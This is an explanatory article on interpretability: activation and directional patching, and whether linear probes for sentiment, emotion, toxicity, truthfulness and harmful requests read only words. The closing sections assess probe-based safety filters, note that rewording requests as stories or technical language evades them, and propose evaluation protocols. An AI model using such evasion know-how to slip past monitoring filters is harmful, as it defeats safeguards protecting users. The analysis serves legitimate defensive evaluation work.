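2. Run it on the "terrible" prompt, but at one chosen place, such as the position of "terrible" after block 10, put in the saved vector from the same place in the first run.
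3. Let the remaining blocks run, and measure the logit difference D again.

The effect is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

effect = (D_patched − D_terrible) / (D_wonderful − D_terrible)

If the patched run gives 1, the effect is 5/8, or 63%. Repeating this for every layer and position shows which ones the output depends on. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

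Patching a whole vector swaps everything that differs between "wonderful" and "terrible", not just their polarity. Tigges and colleagues therefore also used *directional patching*, which swaps only the component along one direction d of length 1. If x is the current vector and x′ the saved one, the patched vector is

x − (x·d)d + (x′·d)d

*Directional ablation* leaves out the last term, so the vector has no component along d. A variant sets the component to its average over many texts. Here are the options for invented two-dimensional vectors, with d = (0, 1):

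| Intervention at "terrible" | Resulting vector |
|---|---|
| None | (3, −2) |
| Full patch from "wonderful", whose vector is (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| Directional patch | (3, 4) |
| Directional ablation to zero | (3, 0) |
| Directional ablation to the average | (3, 1) |

Setting the component to 0 doesn't always make the vector neutral. In this example, the midpoint between the two words is 1, so a vector with a component of 0 is still slightly on the negative side.

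### Why patching at layer 0 always works

At layer 0, the two prompts have identical vectors except at the changed word. Copying the vector for "wonderful" into that position is therefore the same as editing the input, and the model produces the first prompt's output. The patch has a 100% effect for any pair of words that changes the output, whether or not the words relate to sentiment.

Higher up, the effect depends on which positions the researcher patches:

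| Positions patched | Layer 0 | Middle layers | After the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changed word | 100% | Usually falling | 0% |
| The last token | 0% | Usually rising | 100% |
| All positions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By block 10, attention has carried some of the information about "terrible" to later positions, and patching the word's position doesn't remove it. The last token is "very" in both prompts, so patching it at layer 0 changes nothing. After the last block, that token's vector alone determines the prediction. The curves show where the information is at each layer as it moves from the word to the output. A model that only copied the polarity of "wonderful" to the end of the prompt would produce the same pattern.

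The most detailed patching study of sentiment in GPT-2 small is Hatua (2025), *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, which patched each of the model's 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11. Hatua measured how patching changed the prediction of a linear probe on the final layer. The probe was 95% accurate on held-out texts. The experiments therefore test what that probe depends on, not what GPT-2 would write.

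Hatua swapped positive words for negative ones, patched the changed word, and found the strongest effect at layer 0. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect lexical sentiment. That may be true, but this design would put the peak at or near layer 0 for any word swap. In 2,000 pairs, patching sentiment words also had more effect than patching other words, but at layer 0 this is unavoidable if the sentences differ only in the sentiment word.

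A second set of 8,000 pairs changed the context through negation, sarcasm, intensifiers and similar devices. Hatua made three predictions about these pairs, and reports that all three failed:

- Context effects would peak in layers 4 to 8. In fact, none of the types of context peaked in layers 4 to 7. Eight peaked at layer 11 and the others at layers 0 to 2.
- Different types would have different profiles. Instead, 13 of 15 had layers 9, 10 and 11 as their top three. (The description of the dataset lists only 14 types.)
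- The third prediction changes within the paper. The methods section expects effects to concentrate in particular layers, and the results section expects them to spread out. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%.

Hatua concludes that GPT-2 integrates context mainly in its last four layers, but the peaks for different word swaps make this doubtful. One of the "contextual" types is a plain word swap, such as "incredible" for "abysmal", and it peaked at layer 11, while the same kind of swap peaked at layer 0 in the lexical experiment. Another contextual type, which replaced words like "pleasant" with words like "horrible", also peaked at layer 0. So the depth of the peak must depend on something other than whether a word or its context changed.

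The most likely explanation for the failed predictions is the choice of patched positions, which Hatua doesn't specify for the contextual tests. If the patches included the last token, we should expect late peaks, because those patches act right next to the probe. Adding "not" also shifts every later word by one position, and Hatua doesn't explain how such pairs were aligned. The failed predictions are therefore weak evidence against integration in the middle layers.

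### Heads that read the adjective almost as it arrives

A more informative test is to find which components read the word and whether anything has changed its vector before they read it. Tigges and colleagues did this in 2023 for GPT-2 small, with prompts of the form "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". They worked backwards from the output using *path patching*, which changes only what one component passes to another.

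They found nine attention heads that together perform most of the task. Numbering blocks from zero, it works as follows:

1. Heads in blocks 6 and 7 read the adjective and the verb and write sentiment at the second "movie".
2. Heads in blocks 8 and 9 read that summary from the last token.
3. Heads in blocks 9 to 11 also read the adjective and verb directly from the last token.

The output at the second "movie" depended on what earlier heads had written, but the patching experiments found no dependence on any other component's output at the adjective or the verb. The heads apparently read the polarity of "wonderful" much as it came out of the embedding table, even though six or more blocks had run in between. This is the clearest evidence that a model uses the word-level signal a layer-0 probe detects.

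Two things limit the finding. The researchers say they looked almost exclusively at attention heads, so they could have missed a contribution from the first MLP, which can act as a second word lookup. The adjective and verb in each prompt also always agree in sentiment, so the task requires no composition, and a circuit that only passes on word polarity can solve it.

They also measured how much of the signal lies along the sentiment direction. Patching everything the circuit reads at the adjective and verb flipped 97% of predictions and reduced the logit difference by 75%. Patching only the sentiment direction there flipped 58.3% of predictions and reduced the logit difference by 54.8%. A single direction in a 768-dimensional space therefore accounts for nearly three quarters of the change in logit difference.

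### Signs of computation in later layers

The same paper has evidence that GPT-2 small also changes the signal when a word is negated. Tigges and colleagues collected 27 examples of negation and scored the negated word along the sentiment direction at layers 1 and 10. The score changed sign between the two layers in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on which of five methods had found the direction. Because they measured the model's internal state without intervening on it, the results show that the layers compute the sentiment of the word and its negation together, but not that the output depends on it.

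Some of the machinery may be in individual MLP neurons. The researchers looked at neurons whose output points along the sentiment direction and found several that respond to negation:

- A neuron in block 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation.
- One in block 5 activates on negative words that follow contractions such as "didn't".
- One in block 6 activates strongly on "but" after "not bad".

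They traced the first of these further back. A head in block 1 attends from "hesitate" to a preceding "not" but not to a preceding "always". A neuron in block 2 then activates on "hesitate" in "I would always hesitate" but not in "I would not hesitate". Attention brings in the negation and an MLP responds to the combination, as the XOR design requires. The researchers call these examples anecdotal.

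*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) found that ablating certain heads, including one in block 5, made GPT-2 less sensitive to negation on the study's main data. On a second dataset, xNot360, the same ablation moved the sensitivity score in the opposite direction, so it isn't clear that these heads have one general role in handling "not".

On natural reviews, the evidence for computation comes from comparing layers. Tigges and colleagues fitted directions to adjectives in the movie template and used them for directional patching in Pythia-1.4b. They tested 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The two phrases in each pair had the same number of tokens, and Pythia had classified both correctly. The table shows how often patching a single layer reversed the prediction, using the layer that worked best.

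| Direction | Movie template | Review phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

For the review phrases, the patches tended to work best near the middle of the model. The paper argues that a trivial feature of the token embeddings would have worked best in the first or last layer. That is reasonable, but composition isn't the only possible explanation. At layer 0, a directional patch swaps scores between words that happen to occupy the same positions in two unrelated phrases, and a direction fitted to adjectives may work poorly for other parts of speech. A few blocks later, the model has joined words that were split into several tokens and gathered sentiment from several places. Testing only phrases that a bag-of-words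 classifier gets wrong would show whether the middle layers' advantage involves more than collecting word scores.

### What ablating commas shows

A comma has the same embedding in every sentence, so any sentiment at a comma beyond layer 0 must have arrived through attention. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia-2.8b stores a good deal of sentiment at commas. In one test, the prompt says that one person hates parties and another loves them, and ends with "John feels very". They patched what attention heads read from different parts of these statements, keeping the attention weights fixed. The logit difference between "excited" and "nervous" fell by 38% when they patched the words before the commas, 37% when they patched only the commas, and 75% when they patched both.

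The model relied more on such summaries when the statements were further from the end of the prompt. For statements that ended in full stops, patching the full stops had 0.29 times as much effect as patching the phrases before them. After the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens, the ratio rose to 1.15.

They then moved to Stanford Sentiment Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

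| Intervention | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Remove the sentiment direction at commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Replace the whole vector at commas with the average comma vector | 17% | 81% |
| Remove random directions at every token | Under 1% | Over 99% |

The paper's abstract and text give the same results on different scales. In the text, ablating the direction lowers accuracy by 38 percentage points, with 18 points due to commas alone. The abstract gives these drops as shares of above-chance accuracy. Guessing would score 50%, so only 50 points are above chance, and the drops become 76% (38/50) and 36% (18/50).

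The claim that commas carry "nearly half" of the effect holds for accuracy (18/38, or 47%) but not for logit difference (18/71, or 25%). Logit difference is probably the better measure, because accuracy counts only the reviews that cross the boundary between positive and negative.

The results show that the output depends on sentiment that attention has moved to a position with no polarity of its own, such as a comma. All of these figures could arise even if the comma held only the summed polarity of the preceding words, so they don't show that the model has composed anything along the way.

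### When patching a direction is misleading

Distributed alignment search reversed three times as many predictions on review phrases as any other method in the table. Unlike the others, it has the advantage of choosing its direction by how strongly patching changes the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that this can go wrong when the patched direction combines one component that correlates with the feature but doesn't affect the output with another that is normally inactive but does affect it.

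Suppose an internal vector has two numbers. The first is −1 for negative reviews and 1 for positive ones, but nothing later in the model reads it. The second strongly affects the output but is always 0 in practice. The model makes no use of sentiment here at all. Now patch a negative review from a positive one along d = (1, 1)/√2:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it never normally has, and the output changes. The direction looks like a cause of the model's prediction, although a full patch from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) would have had no effect. So a directional patch is suspect if it changes the output more than a full patch at the same place.

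In Tigges and colleagues' template experiment, patching the direction found by distributed alignment search moved the logit difference by 109.8% of the gap between the two prompts. Swapping the whole state would move it by 100%, so the patch overshot. The direction could be an illusion, a risk Tigges and colleagues mention, but the overshoot doesn't prove it. The mean difference is safer because it is computed without using the model's output. It still moved the logit difference by 73.9%, so the effect doesn't depend only on the optimised direction. On real reviews, however, the cautious estimate is that one direction at one layer reverses about 17% of predictions, not 53.5%.

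### Testing whether later layers use the embedding direction

Even a sound directional patch at layer 15 says little about a direction fitted at layer 0, since the blocks may have moved the polarity to a different direction in between. The following sequence would connect the two:

1. Fit a mean-difference direction to the embeddings of half of a list of sentiment words.
2. At layer 0, patch only that direction for pairs of words from the other half. A full patch there gives 100% by construction, so the informative number is the share of it that this one direction recovers. Random directions that change the vector by the same amount provide a control.
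3. Patch the same direction at the word's position in later layers, and compare it with a direction fitted at each of those layers. If both work about equally well, later components still read the original direction. If only the new one works, the blocks have re-encoded the polarity.
4. Use path patching to change only what the embedding passes directly to the heads that read the word. If the effect survives, those heads don't depend on a processed copy.
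5. Repeat the test with negated adjectives.

The last step distinguishes reading words from composing their meanings. In "The film was not wonderful", giving "wonderful" the polarity of "terrible" should make the output more negative if it depends on the word's own score, but more positive if it depends on composed sentiment, because "not terrible" is more positive than "not wonderful".

### Newer and larger models

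Several studies from 2026 have intervened on sentiment in newer models, though none repeats the GPT-2 circuit analysis. The largest effects are in work by Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*. Radwan averaged a model's vectors for short texts in nine emotion categories and took the direction along which the nine averages varied most. Removing it at every layer and position reduced accuracy on SST-2 film reviews:

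| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% |

Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points on average. But these accuracies measure a logistic regression probe trained on the intact model, not the model's own answers. Removing a direction v changes the probe's score by −(w·v)(x·v) even if no later block uses v. If x·v is similar for all texts, the change is roughly constant, and the probe may then put nearly every review in the same class, which could explain an accuracy close to 50%.

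Radwan's steering results also suggest caution. Adding the direction during generation changed the sentiment of the output in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma models. So the biggest drop in probe accuracy came from a family in which steering had no detectable effect.

Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, measured the model's own choice between the answers "positive" and "negative" after removing a seven-dimensional space of emotion directions at one middle layer. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. On tweets, removing this space lowered accuracy by 9.3 and 9.7 points respectively, while removing random spaces of the same dimension lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

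This comparison is unfair, because the emotion space contains much more of the vectors' length. In the 3B model, removing it changed 8.1% of the activations' energy (squared length), while removing a random space changed 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore also removed only part of the emotion component, with the fraction chosen so that the size of the change matched random removal. The extra loss over random removal was then much smaller:

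| Texts | 0.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 2.4 points | 1.1 points |
| SST-2 reviews | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |

Only the results for tweets remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers call both analyses exploratory. The matched test is strict, however. Energy grows with the square of the fraction removed, so the figures imply that the test removed only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The test shows that these directions matter more than arbitrary ones of equal size, but it doesn't estimate how much the model relies on them in total. The experiment used a middle layer, so it also can't distinguish word polarity from composed sentiment.

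In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested patches at every layer of Llama-3.2-1B and two Qwen2.5 models. The patches came from prompts reporting good or bad news, such as being accepted into or rejected from a PhD programme, and went into a neutral version of the same prompt. Patches from bad-news prompts had their strongest effect at 14% to 27% of the model's depth, and those from good-news prompts at 53% to 66%.

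Venkatesh argues that the models process the two separately, but concedes that words such as "rejected" may simply be more distinctive. In a further test, the response usually changed sign when the news switched between good and bad. This rules out topic as the explanation but not word reading, because separate scores for "accepted" and "rejected" would also pass the test. The depths at which the effects peak are also hard to interpret. As described, the method replaces the entire residual stream at a layer, which would have the same effect at every layer. The peaks presumably come from patching only particular positions, which the description doesn't mention.

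For negation, the best evidence from larger models concerns facts rather than sentiment. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear classifier could detect "not" from the vector at the negated word with near-perfect accuracy by layer 4. To find which layers the answer depended on, the researchers stopped the last token from attending to anything but itself and the start marker, a few layers at a time. The model's accuracy fell sharply when they did this around layer 14 of 32, in the middle of the model, where Hatua found no peaks in GPT-2.

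In more than 80% of the examples, the attention outputs around those layers promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas". Yet Llama-3.1-8B preferred the correct answer in only 50.5% of negated prompts. Later attention layers favoured words associated with the term without "not", and switching off these later layers raised accuracy to 67.8%. The model had computed the negation, but its output still depended partly on the negated word itself.

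## Applying the check to emotion, toxicity, truthfulness and harmful requests

Probes for other concepts can also rely on words, to varying degrees. Words alone best predict toxicity and harmful requests from familiar datasets, followed by the sentiment of reviews, then which of ten emotions a text expresses, and last whether a statement is true. This order is approximate because the studies use different models and texts. Apart from sentiment, only emotion has a direct comparison between token embeddings and a later layer. The evidence for toxicity, truthfulness and harmful requests comes from word-count classifiers or from features in the model's early blocks.

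### Ten emotions at layer 0

*From Encoding to Generation* ran the check on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 4,000 short descriptions of situations, 400 for each of ten emotions. The probes used mean-pooled vectors and were tested on 800 descriptions.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Nearest average vector, layer 11 | 52.1% |
| Linear probe, token embeddings | 54.5% |
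| TF-IDF word counts | 54.6% |
| Linear probe, layer 11 | 63.6% |

The gain over layer 0 is 63.6 − 54.5 = 9.1 points. Even if we treat the two scores as independent, the 95% interval is about 4 to 14 points, so the gain is probably real. The ratio R is 0.83, and the error rate is a fifth lower at the later layer than at layer 0.

The two word-only methods score almost the same, which suggests that a linear classifier can get about 55% from the words with this much training data. The layer-11 probe also needs less data. With 80 training texts per emotion it scored 58.7%, more than the embedding probe scored with 320. The type of classifier matters too, since assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average vector at layer 11 did worse than a linear probe on the raw embeddings.

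The average hides large differences between pairs of emotions. In these two-way comparisons, guessing would score 50%:

| Pair | Word counts | Model's internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely or furious | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| Furious or grateful | 87.5% | 98.0% |
| Devastated or sad | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| Angry or furious | 57.2% | 60.9% |
| Afraid or terrified | 61.4% | 60.3% |

Words alone are nearly enough to tell loneliness from fury, because people write about different things when describing each. The model's layers don't help separate "afraid" from "terrified", but that may be because the labels are inconsistent. One description labeled "terrified" mentions only that a tornado came through the area last week, and another writer could easily have labeled it "afraid".

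The results cover one model, and the paper is a preprint in which one appendix still has a placeholder where a result should be.

### Removing the emotion words

A text can express grief without containing "grief" or "sad". In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested whether probes still work on such texts. A clinical psychologist wrote 96 short scenes that each convey one of eight emotions through events and behaviour alone, and 96 neutral scenes on the same topics. The experiments used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

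Probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in all six models, performing best between layers 3 and 6. They were slightly worse at identifying which of eight emotions a scene conveyed, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 that peaked in later layers. For texts that contained emotion words, the AUROC was at least 0.999. Keeman concludes that the models first detect emotional content, without needing emotion words, and only later identify the specific emotion.

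The early ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks because the probes read the colon after "Answer" at the end of a fixed prompt. The rise within a few layers may only mean that attention carried word-level information to that colon.

The scenes also contain some words that reveal the emotion. Keeman (2026), in *AIPsy-Affect*, doubled the set to 192 pairs. In one pair, a father finds that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund, while in the neutral version the fund has grown by four percent. Keeman checked the pairs with VADER, which scores sentiment using a fixed list of words and a few rules. VADER rated the emotional scenes as more negative overall than the neutral ones, partly because of words such as "died" and "wrong".

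Keeman points out that none of the strongly weighted words names an emotion, and for six of the eight emotions the typical score had the wrong sign. This is a good argument that emotion words did not leak into the texts, but a probe could still be reading other words. The reported test statistics imply an AUROC of about 0.69 for VADER, close to the 0.73 for a transformer trained to classify emotions. A classifier trained on these scenes might do better than VADER, because it could learn its own weights for words like "withdrawal". A mean-pooled layer-0 probe on the 192 pairs would test this directly.

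That transformer identified the correct emotion in 82.5% of texts with emotion words but only 5.2% of the scenes without them, below the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven categories. However, it was trained on Reddit comments, while Keeman's probes were trained on scenes like the ones in the test, so their results are not directly comparable.

Two other results in *Whether, Not Which* are harder to explain by emotion words alone:

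- Probes trained on texts with emotion words transferred to the scenes without them, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94. Transfer in the other direction was better, at 0.92 to 0.96.
- In the instruction-tuned 1B model, removing any one of 12 of the 16 attention layers cut accuracy on the scenes by more than 20%. Only one layer was that important for texts with emotion words. In the 8B and 9B models, at most one attention layer was critical for either kind of text.

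The transfer could still depend partly on ordinary words, since "urn" and "grief" occur in similar contexts and may have related embeddings. The second result suggests that the small model needs more computation when the text contains no emotion word.

### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied a much larger model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, starting at the 50th token, and subtracted the average across emotions. They mostly used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They report that layers around that depth represent, in abstract form, the emotion that influences the text the model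 is about to write.

The instructions told Claude not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms in a story. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested whether this stops a probe from reading the emotion from the words. The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written for 12 emotions under the same instructions. Barenholtz represented each story as a plain average of fixed word vectors from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, so no network processed the story.

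On topics that were not in the training set, these averages distinguished each emotion from the other eleven with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. The vector for the emotion's name, without any stories, gave a substantial part of this signal. The same kind of word average separated sentences about pain from closely matched controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. The remaining words can therefore still reveal an emotion when its name is left out, much as tokens in a place name help predict its coordinates.

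This doesn't show that Claude's emotion vectors only read words. Qwen is much smaller and may write more formulaic stories, which would make the words more predictable. There are also no scores for Claude on the same stories. Barenholtz reports that language models keep clear advantages on several of the tests.

A better test of meaning in Sofroniew and colleagues' paper varies a number and keeps the rest of the wording nearly constant. A user says they have taken a certain amount of Tylenol for back pain, and the amount ranges from safe to dangerous. The vectors' activations changed with the dose. The researchers had derived the vectors from stories, not from doses, so the vectors are unlikely to simply encode which numbers are frightening. The test would be stricter if it also used the same numbers in a harmless sentence, such as one about steps walked.

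Sofroniew and colleagues also found that adding the vectors to the model's internal state changed which activities it preferred. The vector for "blissful" raised an activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and the one for "hostile" lowered it by 303. The vectors therefore influence Claude's choices, but a vector that encodes word-level emotion could do that too.

### Toxicity and truthfulness

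Insults and slurs are often enough to identify a toxic text. When Palit and colleagues traced a toxicity probe's score in Gemma 2 2B back to sparse features, two features from the first block's MLP accounted for most of the signal. One responded to language that insults a person's intelligence or rationality, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The first appeared in roughly half the prompts and shifted the score considerably when active.

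These features come from the first block, after one round of attention, so they are not a layer-0 result. They suggest that the probe relies heavily on vocabulary, even though the paired texts were chosen to separate toxicity from surface keywords. Pairing can keep the topic constant, but if the two texts differ mainly in an insult, the insult is the best clue to which one is toxic.

The truthfulness probe had no such early switch. Its most informative features were mostly in the middle layers, including one for place names and one for factual claims in the style of a news agency. We would expect this for statements like "The capital of France is Berlin", because "Berlin" makes the statement false for France but would make it true for Germany. If every city and country occurs equally often in true and false statements, a linear layer-0 probe has the same problem as with "not wonderful".

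Palit and colleagues describe the place-name feature as a falsehood detector, but place names occur in true statements too. A feature that responds to "France" and "Berlin" separately can't distinguish a correct pairing of places from an incorrect one. It may predict the label only because the dataset has more false statements on some topics than on others, in which case a classifier trained on word counts would also predict the label.

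Truthfulness also seems to depend on more scattered computation. In Gemma, removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average toxicity score by 60% and the truthfulness score by 29%. It changed the most likely next token for a quarter of the truthfulness prompts but for none of the toxicity prompts. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing the corresponding truthfulness features had almost no effect on the score, which was already close to zero.

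Deception is even harder to detect from words, at least in principle, because a lie and an honest mistake can be the same sentence. But if the lies in a probe's training data came with an instruction such as "pretend", the probe could still score well by picking up on that word, so it should also be compared with a word-count classifier. Barenholtz cites earlier studies in which truth probes failed to generalise in basic ways.

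### Harmful requests on new datasets

Researchers have proposed probes as filters for harmful requests because they take little compute, and the probes usually do very well in initial tests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Naive Bayes classifiers, which used only counts of words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

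The results changed on new datasets. The table shows results for probes trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval. The new dataset in the table, AdvBench, contains only harmful prompts, so accuracy on it is the share of prompts the probe flagged as harmful.

| Model | Layer | Familiar datasets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | First | 94.2% | 24.0% |
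| | Middle | 99.7% | 38.4% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | First | 97.9% | 23.3% |
| | Middle | 99.6% | 31.7% |
| | Last | 99.5% | 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | First | 97.1% | 32.5% |
| | Middle | 99.9% | 46.0% |
| | Last | 99.6% | 43.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that all layers fail in a similar way. The table also shows that later layers help more on new data. The best layer beats the first by 14 to 18 points on AdvBench, compared with 2 to 6 points on the familiar datasets. Testing only on familiar prompts can therefore understate how much the layers differ in how well they generalise.

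It is unclear which layer "first" refers to here. Wang and colleagues describe it as "after embedding", and their probes read only the last token. If it is layer 0, the high score might come from one dataset ending in question marks and the other in full stops. If it is the first block's output, attention may already have added information from earlier tokens. Either way, the result does not measure how much all the words reveal.

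### Harmless requests in harmful wording

To test what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts while keeping their structure, so that instructions for a bomb became instructions for bread. They then had it reword the harmless versions. A good probe should flag neither. These are the shares it wrongly flagged for AdvBench prompts, after training with Alpaca as the harmless set:

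| Model | Harmful content replaced | Replaced, then reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% |

A probe that responded only to words like "bomb" would have classified the bread recipe as harmless. These probes had apparently also learned the typical phrasing of a harmful prompt. A word-count classifier might make the same mistakes, because that phrasing also consists of words. Running one on the edited prompts would show how much of the problem goes beyond vocabulary.

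Alarming words also caused errors. The probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models classified between 96.5% and 100% of the original prompts correctly. These included prompts from HarmBench, another harmful dataset, of which the trained probes had flagged at most 30.5%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness but the probes don't use that understanding. Testing the models on the edited prompts would make the comparison more convincing, because the originals are easy to classify from their words.

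### More varied training and a question at the end

The near-total failures on new datasets are partly due to Wang and colleagues measuring accuracy, which depends on a fixed threshold. If a new dataset shifts every score downwards, a probe may flag almost nothing while still scoring harmful prompts higher than harmless ones. Training on only one dataset of harmful prompts also makes it easy for the probe to learn that dataset's style.

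In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), who work for the security company Zenity, used 13 datasets and tested each probe on a dataset left out of its training data. They measured AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC for HarmBench was 0.81, meaning the probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 81% of the time. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had flagged only 7.5% to 29% of HarmBench prompts, though the two studies also differ in the layer and type of probe. Probes can still do worse on new data. An earlier study that David and Fomin cite found that AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.16 on unseen datasets.

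They then added a short instruction after each request and read the probe at the end of the instruction. The table shows the average change in AUROC, in hundredths, compared with adding no instruction.

| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
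| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking the model to classify the text helped most where the original probe was weak. For HarmBench on Llama, it raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.91. Meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones, so the benefit seems to come from the request to classify rather than from telling the model what to look for.

The A/B result rules out attack vocabulary in the instruction as the explanation for the gain, but that instruction is identical for every request. David and Fomin argue that the result rules out trigger words, but the requests themselves still contain words such as "bomb", and the model may pass these on more effectively when it expects to classify something. They do not claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

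### When a word-reading probe is good enough

A detector that only reads words can still be useful. A probe that responds to common slurs can work well for hiding forum posts that contain them, because the words themselves are the problem. Word counts also work well for sorting messages about loneliness from messages about anger, and for estimating the share of positive reviews on one website. In each case, the words have a fairly stable connection to the label, and the writers have little reason to disguise them.

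In such cases, it makes sense to try a word-count classifier first. If it matches the probe on new texts, it takes less compute to run and its weights are easier to inspect. A layer-0 probe may do better when training data is scarce, but it had no advantage in the emotion study, which used 3,200 training texts.

Word reading fails when the connection between words and label changes:

- *The meaning stays the same but the wording changes.* Someone can ask for dangerous instructions as a story or in technical language. A fixed test set doesn't show how often this will work, because people who want to evade a filter will keep trying new wordings.
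- *The words stay the same but the meaning changes.* A harassment report may quote an insult without endorsing it. Flagging the report is correct if the aim is to find offensive language, and wrong if it is to find abusive users.

False alarms matter most when the target is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful and a probe catches 90 of them. If 2% of the harmless requests contain alarming words and the probe flags half of those, it raises 999 false alarms, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

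A test of a safety filter should include harmful and harmless requests, each in both typical and unusual wording. Researchers should set the threshold on separate data, then report misses on the harmful requests and false alarms on the harmless ones for each type of wording, for both the probe and a word-count classifier. If the probe does better than the classifier only on typical wording, it is unlikely to help against people who reword their requests.
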